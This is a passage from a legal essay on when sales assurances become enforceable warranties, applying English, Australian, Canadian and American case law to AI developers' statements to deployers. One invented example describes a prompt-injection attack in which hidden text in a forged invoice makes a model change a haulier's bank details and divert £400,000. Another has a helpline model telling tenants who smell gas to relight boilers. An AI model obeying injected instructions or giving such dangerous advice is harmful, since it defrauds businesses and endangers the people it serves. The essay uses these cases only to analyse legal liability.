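Lord Denning's explanation of the decision in *Dick Bentley* is controversial, though the decision itself is not. He said that when a speaker makes a statement in negotiations to get the other side to sign, and it works, that is "prima facie ground for inferring that it was intended as a warranty". The court therefore starts by assuming a promise, but the speaker can rebut the assumption by showing that he was not to blame for the mistake and that holding him to his words would be unreasonable. Williams could have rebutted it, but Smith could not, because he "ought to have known better".

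This would be very useful to a deployer. It would only have to prove that the developer's answer was meant to win the sale and helped to do so, which is true of nearly every answer to a sales questionnaire. The developer would then have to show that it was not at fault, and might have to disclose the internal tests behind its answer to do so.

*Representation or Contractual Term* objects that the presumption is far too wide, because virtually everything a seller tells a buyer in negotiations aims at getting the buyer to sign. Almost every statement would therefore be presumed to be a promise, which would weaken the distinction between a promise and a mere representation that the House of Lords had insisted on in *Heilbut Symons v Buckleton*. The note cites no earlier case that supports the presumption, and points out that Lord Denning cited none either. It is also unclear how much of the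 court agreed with him. Lord Justice Danckwerts did, but Lord Justice Salmon applied the orthodox test, asking whether Smith's statement was "intended and understood as a legally binding promise".

The second half of Lord Denning's test, which asks whether the seller was at fault, is harder to defend because a seller's carelessness does not show whether the seller made a promise. The Wellington reviewer points out that the parties' intention has to exist when they make the contract, so a later finding that the seller was blameless cannot change it. The reviewer is less critical of the first half, since a statement meant to get the buyer to sign is more likely to be a term than a casual remark is. On that view, inducement is a matter of degree, and Lord Denning was wrong to treat it as all or nothing.

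In 1965 an English court had good reason to find a warranty, because damages for many careless misstatements only became available under the Misrepresentation Act 1967. A deployer's lawyers in England would still cite Lord Denning, but they would be unwise to rely on his presumption alone.

### Is the test circular?

Atiyah's more basic objection is that asking whether the speaker gave a warranty is a circular way to decide liability. "Warranty" is largely shorthand for the conclusion that the speaker is liable if the statement turns out to be untrue, so the court needs some other reason for liability before it can apply the label. In effect, the court decides the result first and then finds an intention to support it.

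Atiyah argues that to intend a warranty, a speaker must intend to accept strict liability, meaning liability without fault, if the statement proves untrue. Few people have that in mind when they state a fact, even in business. Someone who makes a promise normally knows that they are taking on a commitment, but someone who says a car has done 20,000 miles may simply believe that it has. In his view, the law imposes liability in both cases for a mixture of reasons, including the speaker's consent, which counts for more in some cases than in others.

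Atiyah thinks the wording of the intention test matters little in practice, because courts so easily find intention where the speaker had special knowledge. *Dick Bentley* largely supports this view. Smith could have checked his statement and Bentley couldn't, and that explains the result better than intention does. But if Atiyah were right, we would expect an expert seller to lose nearly every time, and in the leading Australian case the expert won.

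### An estimate of a boat's speed

Before Mr Blakney ordered a motor cruiser from the boat builders J J Savage & Sons, they sent him a letter comparing the engines he could choose from. For one of these, a General Motors diesel called the 4/53, they wrote "Estimated speed 15 M.P.H." Blakney replied, "I prefer upon your advice the G.M. 4/53", and signed a contract for a boat with that engine. The written contract did not promise any speed. The boat never reached 15 miles an hour, and Blakney sued, claiming that the statement in the letter was a collateral warranty.

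Blakney lost at trial and won on appeal in the state of Victoria, according to ohlawdblog's *Case Brief example* (2015). The High Court of Australia then restored the trial judge's result in *J J Savage & Sons v Blakney* (1970). The appeal court seems to have thought it enough that Blakney would never have signed without the statement about speed. The High Court disagreed, because the same is true of any innocent representation that induces a contract. It held that the right question was whether the builders had promised, in return for Blakney's order, that the boat would reach the stated speed.

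The judges then set out three courses that had been open to Blakney once he had the letter:

- He could have required the builders to put the speed into the specification. The speed would then have been a condition of the main contract.
- He could have asked for a promise that the boat would reach the speed, and refused to order without it. The promise could have taken any form, "whether as an assurance, guarantee, promise or otherwise".
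- He could form his own judgement about the engine, relying on the opinion of builders whose reputation and experience he respected.

Only the promise sought before ordering would have created a collateral warranty. The court found no evidence that Blakney had asked for one or tried to change the specification. He had treated the builders' estimate as a good enough basis for his own decision, as his reply about preferring the engine "upon your advice" suggested.

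The High Court accepted that the builders meant the statement in their letter to have commercial significance, that speed was important to Blakney, that they intended him to act on the estimate, and that he did. Those facts would have been enough for Lord Denning's presumption, but the court still found no promise. The builders also knew far more about boats and engines than Blakney, so the case is some evidence against the idea that courts simply find against the party who knew more. The word "estimated" in the letter also mattered.

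A deployer can easily ask a developer to turn an estimate into a promise. Suppose a developer's solutions engineer writes that the model's "estimated" rate of unauthorised actions in the customer's setting is one in ten thousand. The deployer can reply that it will only go ahead if the developer confirms that the rate will not exceed that figure. If the developer confirms it, the deployer has the promise that Blakney lacked. If not, the deployer has learned that the developer is unwilling to guarantee its estimate. The tenant in *De Lassalle v Guildford* did much the same with the drains.

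### A truck that was "capable of doing the work"

Few assurances are as clearly hedged as "estimated speed". The statement in *Gooch v Byrt Ford* was general and unqualified, and the three judges of the Federal Court disagreed about it.

Mr Gooch carted soil, sand and gravel and needed to replace his truck. Mr Donohue, who worked for the dealer Byrt Ford, met him at a quarry near Canberra, loaded a new Ford truck with 18.6 tons of stone and drove him around in it. Gooch wanted a bigger engine, which the dealer could not supply for months. According to Gooch, Donohue assured him that the truck "was capable of doing the work that I was doing". Gooch said he wanted a reliable truck that would not be off the road with breakdowns. A finance company bought the truck from the dealer and leased it to Gooch and his business partner. Over the next two years the truck needed three engine replacements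 and many other repairs, and was out of use for nearly 85 days. Then part of the rear suspension broke and the truck overturned.

Two of the judges held that Donohue's assurance was a promise. Gooch had explained in some detail what he needed the truck for, and his worries about reliability must have been obvious. The dealer had put Donohue forward as someone who could speak with authority about the vehicle. Donohue made unqualified statements of fact, and Gooch decided to go ahead very soon afterwards. The majority raised the total award from about A$29,000 to about A$65,000, including interest.

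Justice Davies disagreed. He thought the assurance was too general, because Gooch had never told Donohue what loads the truck would have to carry. The truck could cart soil and sand, but it was not durable enough for the work. Gooch had also watched a demonstration with others from the trade, said he would think about whether the truck was suitable, and then made up his own mind. Ford and the engine maker Caterpillar had both given written warranties that excluded lost earnings. He therefore thought that anyone who wanted a further promise from the dealer would expect it to be clear.

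This case is the closest of the cases to an ordinary AI purchase. Gooch's contract was with a finance company and the assurance came from someone else, yet nobody disputed that he could enforce it if it was a promise. He ran something like a pilot, and standard warranty documents already covered some of the same matters. A salesperson would typically say "capable of doing the work" to a customer who has just described a use.

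A deployer should not rely too heavily on the majority's decision, though. Byrt Ford never called Donohue to give evidence, so Gooch's account went unchallenged, and the dealer had already accepted liability for the broken suspension. Both facts influenced the majority, and a developer with good lawyers would be unlikely to repeat either. The safer lesson, on which all three judges would probably have agreed, is that Gooch's case would have been much easier if he had told Donohue how heavy the loads were and how many days a year he needed the truck on the road.

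### "Looked after at renewal time"

The High Court returned to the subject in *Crown Melbourne*. Crown owned a casino complex where companies run by Mr Zampelis leased two restaurants. In 2005 Crown offered new five-year leases that obliged the tenants to carry out a major refurbishment and gave them no right to renew. Zampelis worried that five years was too short to recover the cost. At a meeting in December 2005, Crown's representative, Mr Boesley, told him that if he spent the money he would be "looked after at renewal time". The tenants did the work and handed over the signed leases. Crown later invited tenders for the premises and, in December 2009, told the tenants to leave when their leases ended.

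A tribunal in Victoria found a collateral contract because it thought a reasonable person would have understood Boesley to be promising to offer the tenants another five years, on terms that Crown would choose. It awarded the two tenants a total of about A$1.6 million for lost profits. The state's Supreme Court overturned that decision, and its Court of Appeal agreed that there was no collateral contract. The High Court reached the same conclusion by five judges to two (McCabes, *Misrepresentations over milk*, 2019). The High Court also rejected the tenants' alternative claim that fairness prevented Crown from going back on its word.

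Chief Justice French and Justices Kiefel and Bell agreed with the trial judge that the phrase was no more than "vaguely encouraging". It "did not have the quality of a contractual promise of any kind". It might have meant that Crown would ensure the tenants recovered their refurbishment costs, but the tenants had never argued that. Justice Keane thought it could mean anything from some payment to favourable consideration for other opportunities. Justice Nettle added that even a promise to offer a new lease would have been illusory, because Crown could have set whatever rent it liked.

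The context counted against the tenants as much as the words did. The parties were experienced and put important matters in writing. A year earlier, when Zampelis's assistant suggested that Crown had promised a further term under the previous leases, Boesley had denied it by email. Crown had then sent summaries of the proposed terms, including the five-year limit, and Zampelis had accepted them "unconditionally". A reasonable person who had read that correspondence would not think that Boesley had committed Crown to five more years in a meeting. The tribunal had also rejected Zampelis's own account of the conversation as exaggerated, and the wording it accepted came partly from his bank manager's handwritten note.

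Justices Gageler and Gordon would have upheld the tribunal. Gageler J did not think a promise to make an offer was incomplete, and he thought that what the words conveyed was a question of fact for the tribunal, which had heard the witnesses. The majority treated whether the statement was a promise as a question of law, so an appeal court could decide it afresh. A deployer that wins on this issue in Australia should therefore expect that the decision could be challenged on appeal.

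AI suppliers give assurances like Boesley's when a customer asks what will happen after the model it has built on is retired. An account manager may well reply that the developer will take care of its existing customers. After *Crown Melbourne*, the customer would probably struggle to turn that reply into an obligation to keep the old model running or to hold the price of the new one. "This version will stay available to you until the end of 2028" would be easier to enforce, because a court could tell whether the developer had kept its word and could work out the customer's loss from a breach.

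### The American rule

Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states have adopted with variations, governs sales of goods. Under section 2-313, a seller's factual statement or promise about the goods creates an express warranty if it becomes part of the basis of the bargain. The seller need not use words such as "warrant" or "guarantee", or specifically intend to make a warranty. Statements that only praise the goods, give an opinion of them or say what they are worth do not create a warranty.

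Atiyah's history helps to explain why American law differs from English law on this point. In *Heilbut*, Lord Moulton attributed the requirement of intention to Lord Holt, a judge of around 1700. Atiyah points out that Holt said nothing of the kind, and that his own report of one of the cases treats a "bare affirming" as a warranty. The requirement came from a 1789 judgment by Mr Justice Buller, who was explaining an old case in which a seller had claimed that a lease was worth £150 and the buyer could not get £100 for it. Requiring intention made sense there, since buyers normally discount what sellers say about value. English judges went on to apply the requirement to statements of plain fact, while American judges mostly asked only whether the seller had intended to state a fact rather than give an opinion or sales talk.

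Under the Code, Williams would probably have lost. He stated the year of the car he was selling, and his honest mistake would not have been a defence, though he could have argued that he was only passing on what the registration book showed. Smith would have lost quickly. The boat builders in *Savage* would have had a better chance, because a court could read "estimated" as opinion, but showing that they had not promised that speed would not have been enough.

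The "basis of the bargain" requirement partly serves the purpose that intention serves in England. The Code does not define the phrase. Its official comments suggest that a seller's factual statements during the bargain normally become part of it, that the buyer need not prove any particular reliance on them, and that a seller who wants to take a statement out of the bargain must bring clear proof. Not all courts have followed the comments. Some require the buyer to show that it relied on the statement, while others presume reliance and let the seller disprove it. The difference would matter to a deployer whose staff filed a safety report without ever reading it.

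Article 2 of the Code may not cover a model that customers use over the internet, because it applies to transactions in goods, which essentially means movable things. Courts have often applied it to software, especially when the customer received a copy on a disk or as part of a computer system. A customer who sends text to a developer's servers and gets text back receives no copy of the model, so the transaction looks much more like buying a service.

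The deployer can answer that the model is a standard product, supplied to thousands of customers without individual work for any of them, and that the reasons for holding sellers to their factual claims apply equally to the developer. A court that accepted this could apply section 2-313 by analogy even if the Code did not govern the contract. A deployer that downloads a model's weights and runs them itself has a stronger argument, because its position is closer to that of the buyers in the software cases. If Article 2 does not apply, the deployer has to rely on the state's general contract law, which may or may not recognise an express warranty in a contract for services. Whether section 2-313 applies may be the most important unsettled question for American deployers, because it decides whether they have to prove a promise at all.

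### One answer, for and against

An invented example shows how the signs combine. A freight company plans to have a model read invoices from thousands of small hauliers and update its payment records. Its security team worries about prompt injection, in which someone hides text in a document so that the model will follow it as an instruction. The company's questionnaire asks the developer whether hidden text in an invoice could make the model change a haulier's bank details. The developer replies: "No. We have tested the model extensively against hidden instructions and it is suitable for this use." Nine days later, the company signs with a cloud platform. The following spring, hidden text in a forged invoice makes the model change a haulier's bank details, and £400,000 goes to a fraudster.

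Several facts support the company's case. Only the developer knows which attacks it tried, how many worked and how the latest version compared with the last. If its own results showed that one attack in fifty succeeded, the developer was in the same position as Smith, who could have learned the true mileage by asking. The company asked about one risk that plainly mattered to it, and the answer, given just before the contract, began with a flat "No".

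But the developer can reply that only the freight company knew how it would use the model. The company wrote the model's instructions, chose which systems the model could change, and decided whether a person would approve new bank details. Each choice affects whether an attack succeeds, and the company could change any of them after the developer had answered. A bystander who knew the industry would also doubt that any developer meant to guarantee that no attack using hidden text would ever succeed. And "suitable for this use" is very close to what Donohue told Gooch, which persuaded only two of the three judges.

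The developer's gap in knowledge is easier to close than the freight company's, because the company can explain its plans in a paragraph, while the developer will rarely hand over its test records. So a lot depends on what the company wrote in the questionnaire. If it wrote that the invoices would come from unknown senders, that the model could edit bank details and that no person would check the changes, it did what Gooch should have done, and the developer's "No" was an answer about that arrangement. If it asked the question in one line, the developer can fairly argue that its answer was about the model in general. Advice in the reply that the company should run its own tests would also help the developer, but mainly on questions about the company's own set-up. Few customers can reproduce a developer's programme of attacks, so a court should give that advice less weight when the question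 is how well the model resists attacks.

The reply also contains three statements, which a court could treat differently. "We have tested the model extensively" is the easiest to treat as a promise, because the developer was describing its own conduct, but it would help the freight company little unless the testing was thin. "It is suitable for this use" is the vaguest. "No" would help the company most, and with a full description of the set-up in the questionnaire, an English court would probably treat it as promissory. The court might still read it as a promise only that the model would withstand the kinds of attack known at the time. The freight company would then have to prove that the attack hidden in the forged invoice was of a known kind.

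## Opinions, estimates and forecasts

The developer that told the freight company "No" was unusually blunt. Developers more often write that they believe or expect something. If it turns out to be wrong, they can argue that they gave only a judgement, that the customer knew this, and that they therefore promised nothing. The boat builders in *Savage v Blakney* won partly because they had presented the boat's speed as an estimate.

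A sentence that sounds like a judgement may also state facts. A listener who knows that a forecast is uncertain may still reasonably think that the speaker took care over it, so the speaker may have promised that care was taken, even without promising an outcome.

Suppose a housing association wants to use an AI model to answer its tenants' helpline. It describes the helpline in a questionnaire, and the model's developer replies: "We believe the model is safe to deploy, and we expect harmful outputs to be rare." The association then signs a contract with a cloud platform to use the model. Later, the model tells several tenants who smell gas to relight their boilers.

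### Land that had never carried sheep

The opinion defence succeeded in *Bisset v Wilkinson* (1926), which the Privy Council heard on appeal from New Zealand. A landowner told two buyers that his land would carry 2,000 sheep all year round. One buyer had never farmed, but the other had managed the sheep on his father's large farm, and his father inspected the land and advised him. After two years the buyers cut their flock and turned to crops and dairying. When the seller sued for money due under the contract, the buyers asked the court to undo the sale or award damages for fraud or breach of warranty.

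Papers Past's *Privy Council Case*, a 1926 newspaper report, reprints much of the judgment. The judges gave most weight to the fact that, as both sides knew, the seller had never farmed sheep on that land, and apparently nobody else had. His figure could therefore only be an opinion, and a buyer cannot undo a contract just because an honest opinion proves wrong.

The judges added that calling a conclusion an opinion would not necessarily protect a seller if no reasonable person with the seller's knowledge could have reached it. The buyers also never proved that the figure was wrong. Equally competent experts disagreed about the land, and prices fell so far that the buyers would have lost money even with 3,000 sheep. The case therefore gives less support to a speaker whose estimate proves badly wrong.

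A developer would be in much the same position as this seller if the association asked how well the model would handle a local dialect that neither of them had tested. But the developer knows more than the association about the model's general safety, because it has run tests that the association has not seen.

### The most desirable tenant

The seller's greater knowledge decided an earlier case about a hotel. According to isurv's *Smith v Land and House Property Corporation*, auction particulars in the 1880s described the hotel as let to "a most desirable tenant", Mr Frederick Fleck. Fleck had paid one quarter's rent in small amounts and under pressure, and had not paid the next by the time of the auction. The court held that the description was more than an opinion because it amounted to a false assertion that nothing had happened to suggest that Fleck was undesirable.

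Whether a tenant is desirable is a matter of judgement, but the sellers knew how Fleck paid and the bidders didn't. Lord Justice Bowen explained that when one side knows the facts best, its opinion often implies that it knows facts that justify the opinion. In a later lease dispute reported in Estates Gazette, the court applied the same rule and noted that the Privy Council had approved it in *Bisset*. *Bisset* is consistent with the Fleck decision because neither side in *Bisset* knew much more than the other.

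This rule also applies to statements that use words such as "believe". In *Brown v Raphael* (1958), the Court of Appeal held that a statement of belief by a seller's solicitors implied that they had reasonable grounds for it. So if the housing association's developer had test results showing that the model often gave dangerous advice, adding "we believe" to its assurance would not protect it.

These two cases, however, concerned misrepresentation, so they help a deployer show that an opinion implied a false fact, but not that the speaker promised anything. The most useful case on whether the speaker made a promise is about a petrol station.

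### A forecast of 200,000 gallons

In 1961 Esso was considering a vacant site on a busy street in Southport. Its staff forecast that a filling station there would sell 200,000 gallons a year by the second year after development, and Esso bought the site relying on that figure. The planning authority then made Esso build the station with the pumps behind the showroom, where passing drivers could not see them, but Esso did not revise the forecast.

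The Court of Appeal's *Esso Petroleum Company Limited v. Philip Lionel Mardon* (1976) concerned a sales estimate of 200,000 gallons that two Esso managers gave Philip Mardon, a prospective tenant, in 1963. Mardon thought 100,000 to 150,000 was more realistic, but he deferred to one of the managers, Mr Leitch, who had forty years' experience in the trade. He took a three-year tenancy. The station sold 78,000 gallons in its first fifteen months, and its yearly sales from April 1963 were 58,375, 83,306 and 86,502 gallons. Mardon lost more than £6,000 of capital and ran up a large overdraft.

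The trial judge, Mr Justice Lawson, held Esso liable in negligence but found no warranty, because in his view a warranty required the speaker to say, in effect, "I guarantee that this will happen". The Court of Appeal agreed that Esso had not guaranteed the sales, but held that it had broken a promise to forecast them with reasonable care and skill. Lord Denning said that a court can find such a promise when a party with special knowledge and skill makes a forecast, intending the other side to act on it, and the other side does so. *Bisset* did not help Esso, because Esso knew the town's traffic and the sales at comparable stations, and Mardon did not.

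Lord Denning compared the forecast to statements in shipping contracts that a vessel is "expected to load" by a certain date. Someone who makes such a statement without reasonable grounds is in breach, even though they never promised that the ship would load on time. The comparison helps a deployer whose developer wrote "we expect".

The three judges described Esso's promise slightly differently. Lord Justice Ormrod put it as "after careful consideration we have assessed" the station's sales at 200,000 gallons. Lord Justice Shaw said Esso had warranted that the information it held put the station in the 200,000-gallon class. Esso had broken its promise on any of these versions, but the differences could matter for AI. A small developer might adapt another company's open model and repeat that company's safety results without running its own tests. If the results are good and still apply, the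 developer might satisfy Shaw LJ's version, but it would probably fail Ormrod LJ's because it never made a careful assessment.

### Weaker than a guarantee, and easier to prove

A promise of reasonable care protects a deployer less than a promise of the result. Ormrod LJ said Esso would not have been in breach if an unforeseen traffic diversion, or a rival station across the street, had kept sales down. Similarly, a developer would not break such a promise just because someone invented a new attack on the model after the deployer signed. Mardon also recovered only what he lost by taking the tenancy, not the profits he would have made from sales of 200,000 gallons.

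But a deployer will often find the weaker promise easier to prove. A reasonable buyer seldom thinks an expert is guaranteeing an uncertain outcome, but usually thinks the expert took care over a figure offered to win the contract. Even a buyer who doubts the figure can reasonably think this, as Mardon did.

The deployer must then prove that the developer did not take reasonable care, and a bad outcome is only some evidence of that. Mardon could point to a specific mistake: Esso kept quoting a forecast for a station whose pumps faced the street, though his did not. An AI developer would make much the same mistake if it quoted test results from before it retrained the model or removed a filter. A deployer may not find this out until the parties exchange documents in litigation. Esso's internal papers came out that way and showed how heavily the company itself had relied on the 200,000 figure.

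Canadian courts often say that an estimate is not a guarantee or warranty, and vLex's *Saxby and Pokorny v. Fowler* excerpts several examples. Similarly, the forecast in *Esso* did not guarantee the sales. But an Ontario case shows that courts there will hold professionals responsible for their figures. Schwartz (1978), in *Hedley Byrne and Pre-Contractual Misrepresentations*, describes how a trustee in bankruptcy told a bidder that some stock had a retail value of $33,500, roughly double the true figure. The bidder won in negligence, and the Ontario Court of Appeal indicated that it would also have found a breach of a collateral contract if the bidder had argued for one.

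### How much care is reasonable

Methods for testing AI models are still changing quickly, so it may be hard to tell what a careful developer would have done. The Supreme Court of Canada dealt with a similar problem in *Hodgins v Hydro-Electric Commission* (1975). *Torts* (1976), a note in the *Ottawa Law Review*, analyses the case. In 1967 Robert Hodgins planned to add an indoor swimming pool to his house. Mr Runions, a sales technician at the local electricity supplier, estimated the cost of heating the room. The bills came to twice the estimate.

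Runions had used the trade's standard calculation, which ignored the heated water, and had treated the room as if it had a concrete floor. The trade had no official method for rooms with pools, and experts testified that they would have made the estimate the same way. The majority found that he had not been negligent.

Hodgins sued in negligence, but Lord Denning said in *Esso* that a professional adviser owes the same duty of care with or without a contract. So a developer that followed the usual testing practice of its day would have a good argument that it kept a promise of reasonable care, even if researchers later found that practice inadequate.

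Two of the Canadian judges thought that following trade practice was not enough. Mr Justice Spence, dissenting, thought that even an ordinary person would have asked how warm the water would be. He relied on an American case in which tugs without radios lost their cargo in a gale, and the court held that a whole industry can lag behind what is prudent. Chief Justice Laskin agreed with the majority that Hodgins should lose, but said that the care required depends on what the customer asked for and what the speaker "has unqualifiedly represented that he can give". The trial judge had similarly held that Runions should have warned Hodgins that nobody in the trade yet knew how to make this kind of estimate.

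The *Ottawa Law Review* note prefers Laskin CJ's approach, which seems the best fit for AI. The housing association had described its helpline, and gas leaks are an obvious subject for a tenant to raise. If the developer ran only the industry's usual tests, and those did not cover emergencies in the home, the majority's approach might protect it. On Laskin CJ's approach it would probably be liable, because it could have added one sentence saying what it had not tested.

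### A contract nobody made?

There is no record that anyone who met Mardon in 1963 promised him care or skill. Leitch gave him a number, and the judges read into it a promise about how Esso had arrived at the number. They may have wanted Mardon to win and looked for a contract that would let him. He could not use the Misrepresentation Act 1967 because Esso had spoken before it came into force. Lord Denning recalled that, in the years before the Act, courts had often turned innocent misrepresentations into warranties "and thereby did justice". Schwartz calls intention an "elastic criterion" and warns that relabelling a misrepresentation as a warranty may be fair in one case but makes the law harder to predict.

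That criticism has some force, but contracts often include obligations that neither side mentions. A solicitor has to be competent even though clients rarely ask for a promise of competence. If Mardon had asked whether Esso had worked out the figure carefully, the managers would surely have said yes. One of them, Mr Allen, testified that others had checked it, adding "Oh, very much so". Shaw LJ thought it absurd that Esso could expect a man to stake all his capital on an opinion it had given casually and took no responsibility for. The promise the court found was also modest, and Esso could have avoided it by telling Mardon that the figure was a guess or predated the change of plan.

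This reply is convincing where an expert gives an important figure to a particular customer who is deciding whether to sign. It is less convincing for a sentence on a public web page, whose author does not know who will read it or why. Ormrod LJ called the facts of *Esso* exceptional because the forecast was vital to both sides' calculations. He said that courts need much stronger evidence before treating a forecast as contractual.

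Esso was also Mardon's landlord, so he did not need a separate contract with anyone else. A deployer that bought through a cloud platform would have to rely on *Esso* and *Shanklin Pier* together, which should be possible.

### What "we believe" implies in American securities law

The most detailed modern treatment of "we believe" is in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had stated in the document it filed before selling shares to the public that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued under a statute that makes a company liable for untrue statements of material fact in such a document, and for omissions that make its statements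 misleading. They did not have to prove intent to deceive.

Justice Kagan held that an honest opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. Someone who says "I think the coffee is hot" leaves room for doubt. But an opinion can mislead if it leaves out facts about how the speaker formed it. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, investors will expect it to have made some meaningful legal inquiry, and they have cause to complain if it never consulted a lawyer or if its lawyers advised the opposite. A company need not disclose, however, that one junior lawyer had doubts if six senior colleagues approved.

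The Court also said that a reasonable reader takes account of hedges, the surrounding text and the customs of the industry. More specific opinions imply more research. A chief executive who believes there are 1.3 million televisions in the warehouse seems to have checked more carefully than one who believes there is enough stock to meet demand.

The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Omnicare had misled anyone. Deployers cannot use this statute to sue over a disappointing model, because it protects people who buy shares. But Kagan J drew on the ordinary law of misrepresentation, including Bowen LJ's judgment about the hotel, so an American court might well adopt her reasoning when deciding what a developer's opinion implied. If section 2-313 of the Commercial Code applied, the deployer could then try to argue that the implied fact was an express warranty.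 This argument would be new, since the section excludes opinions.

### The housing association's two sentences

A reasonable association told "we believe the model is safe to deploy" would probably assume that the developer had run serious safety tests on the version it was offering, that qualified people had studied the results, and that the results supported the conclusion. It would not assume that the model would never cause harm or that everyone had agreed. One engineer's objection is like the junior lawyer's doubts in Kagan J's example. But if the team in charge of testing had advised against release, the developer withheld something any buyer would have expected to hear.

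The developer probably also acted on its own judgement that the model was "safe to deploy" when it released it, much as Esso bought the site because of its own forecast. That makes it harder for the developer to dismiss the sentence as casual. The developer's better argument is that it was describing the model's release to customers in general and had not assessed a helpline for tenants. The association's description of the helpline in the questionnaire weakens that argument.

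"We expect harmful outputs to be rare" is about frequency, so the association would assume that the developer had measured something. If staff had only tried a few dozen prompts by hand, the sentence would imply research that never happened. A handful of dangerous replies about gas would not show that the developer had been careless, because a helpline that gives a million replies a month will produce about a hundred harmful ones even if only one reply in 10,000 is harmful. The association's lawyers would do better to find out what the developer tested, on which version, and what it found. If the developer had put a number in its reply, the association could reasonably have assumed a more thorough investigation, and the lawyers could compare the number with the test records.

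The unpredictability of AI systems helps both sides. A developer can argue that any business buyer knows that tests before release often fail to predict later performance, and so would not take a forecast as a guarantee. If neither side understood a particular use, the developer can also argue that they were equally ignorant, like the parties in *Bisset*.

The developer knows far better than its customers how unreliable its tests are. If it states an expectation without any warning, a customer may reasonably infer that it has good grounds for trusting the tests on this point. Nobody can sensibly guarantee how a model will behave, so the care behind the tests is one of the few things a customer can rely on. The model's unpredictability therefore makes a promise of the outcome less likely and a promise of reasonable care more likely.

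The housing association would have been better placed if it had also asked, before signing, whether the tests covered emergencies such as gas leaks. If the developer had said no, the association would have a much weaker claim over the gas advice, but it would also have had good reason to send those calls to a person.

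## Puffery and claims too vague to enforce

The developer's statement "We believe the model is safe to deploy" gave the housing association some basis for a claim, because it implied that someone had tested the model. The slogan "safety you can trust" would have given it much less, since it is hard to think of any fact that would make the slogan false. Lawyers call this kind of praise puffery, or a mere puff.

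A listener can reasonably rely on an opinion as the speaker's sincere judgement, and as one based on facts if the speaker knows more than the listener, but cannot reasonably rely on puffery. In 2026 a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed a claim over the motto of the *New York Times* because "no reasonable consumer relies on puffery". In the ruling, quoted in Spill's *Court Dismisses Fraud Claim Against NY Times*, the judge contrasted "vague, highly subjective claims" with detailed factual ones and cited an earlier decision on the insurer Allstate's slogan, "You're in good hands with Allstate".

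Sincerity therefore matters for opinions but hardly at all for puffery. A developer misstates its opinion if it calls a model safe to deploy when its staff think otherwise. But if it calls itself "world-class" when its staff think it is average, a court will probably not grant a remedy.

A serious assurance can also be too vague to enforce. In *Crown Melbourne*, restaurant tenants could not enforce an assurance that they would be "looked after at renewal time".

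Under section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, neither a seller's opinion nor its "commendation of the goods" creates a warranty (California text, Justia, *2025 California Code*, 2025). A deployer claiming breach of an express warranty therefore gains nothing by showing that the developer's words were opinion rather than puffery. The difference matters if the deployer claims for misrepresentation or fraud.

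Courts decide whether words are puffery by looking at how specific they are, whether they can be measured or checked, how much the buyer knows, and the setting. A claim can be checkable without containing a number. Frankfurt Kurnit's *What's Puffery When Advertising Dog Treats* describes warranty claims in a New Jersey federal court over a pet food company's marketing. The court allowed the claim about "inspected and independently tested", since it was possible to check whether anyone outside the company had tested the treats. It classed "best treats for your pet" and a line about going to "great lengths" to maintain quality as puffery. The setting can turn a boast into a promise, as the smoke ball company's £1,000 bank deposit did.

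### Eight statements about copiers

The most useful American case for a business buyer is *Royal Business Machines v Lorraine* (Syfert, *Royal Bus. MacHines Inc. v. Lorraine Corp*), because the judges had to sort eight sales claims about the same products. Over eighteen months in the mid-1970s, Michael Booher and his company Lorraine bought 114 copiers of one model and 14 of another from Royal, and leased them to their own customers. The machines had problems, and a trial judge found that Royal had made and breached eight express warranties. He awarded Booher and Lorraine about $1.17 million, including $460,000 in punitive damages.

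In 1980 the federal appeal court for the Seventh Circuit, applying Indiana's version of the Code, overturned the award and ordered a new trial. Its "decisive test" was whether the seller had asserted a fact that the buyer did not know. A statement was only an opinion if the seller had no special knowledge of the matter and the buyer could be expected to have its own view.

Three of the eight claims were sales talk. Royal had said that the machines and their parts were "of high quality", which the court called the kind of puffing to be expected in any sale. Royal had also said that experience and testing showed the frequency of repairs to be "very low". The court thought this too unspecific to be a warranty, though it sounds more like a report of evidence than the first claim does. The third claim was that Booher would make substantial profits by leasing the machines.

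Another claim, that replacement parts were readily available, was a statement of fact but not a warranty, because it did not relate to the goods. The court said the same of Royal's claim that supplies would cost half a cent a copy. Both statements could still support a fraud claim, which does not require a statement to relate to the goods. An AI developer's statement that its support engineers are on call day and night would raise the same difficulty if the Code applied, because it describes the developer's service and not the model. The English collateral contract has no equivalent limit, so the landlord's promise could have been binding even if it had been about the neighbours instead of the drains.

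The court accepted that the remaining statements could be warranties:

- Maintenance would cost half a cent a copy.
- Royal had extensively tested the machines and they were ready for market.
- The machines were safe and could not cause fires.
- The second model would need a service call every 7,000 to 9,000 copies.

The claims about service calls and "very low" repairs concerned almost the same thing, but only the service-call claim, which gave numbers, could be a warranty. Royal objected that the figures were predictions, but the court replied that a statement about future performance can be a warranty. It cited an Indiana case in which a seller had said that his cows would give six gallons of milk a day. It distinguished a Georgia case in which a salesman had described his gas consumption figures as estimates. Royal's own representative had testified about the cost figures that "nobody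 ever implied they were estimates". Using the word "estimate" had helped the boat builders in *Savage v Blakney*.

The testing claim matters most for AI. Booher testified that Royal's representative told him, "They have been well tested" and "They are great machines". The second remark is puffery. The court treated the first as a statement of fact although it contained no number, and compared it to a seller's statement that his cattle had been vaccinated and were ready for the farm. A developer that writes "we have tested this model extensively" may therefore be unable to rely on the puffery defence. The deployer will still have difficulty proving the claim false unless the testing was thin, because "extensively" sets no minimum.

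In early 1975 a customer reported a fire in one of the machines. Booher rang Royal's service department, which said that "that couldn't happen". The appeal court pointed out that this assurance could not have induced any purchase before the call. Booher had also received complaints of "burn jams" from February 1975, and a buyer cannot rely on a statement that its own experience has shown to be untrue. The trial judge should therefore have considered each purchase separately, since an assurance that was a warranty in the first sale might not have been one a year later. Similarly, if a deployer pays monthly for access to a model and its logs show in March that the model ignores permissions, the deployer will struggle to rely on last year's assurance for what it bought in April.

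### The same words to different buyers

Under *Royal*, whether a statement is a warranty depends on what the buyer knew, so the same words can be puffery to one buyer and a warranty to another. According to Syfert, a Texas court that cited *Royal* in 2011 also quoted a 1937 decision, under which "the slightest divergence from mere praise" can become a warranty where the seller knows far more than the buyer. That favours deployers, who know far less about a model than its developer does.

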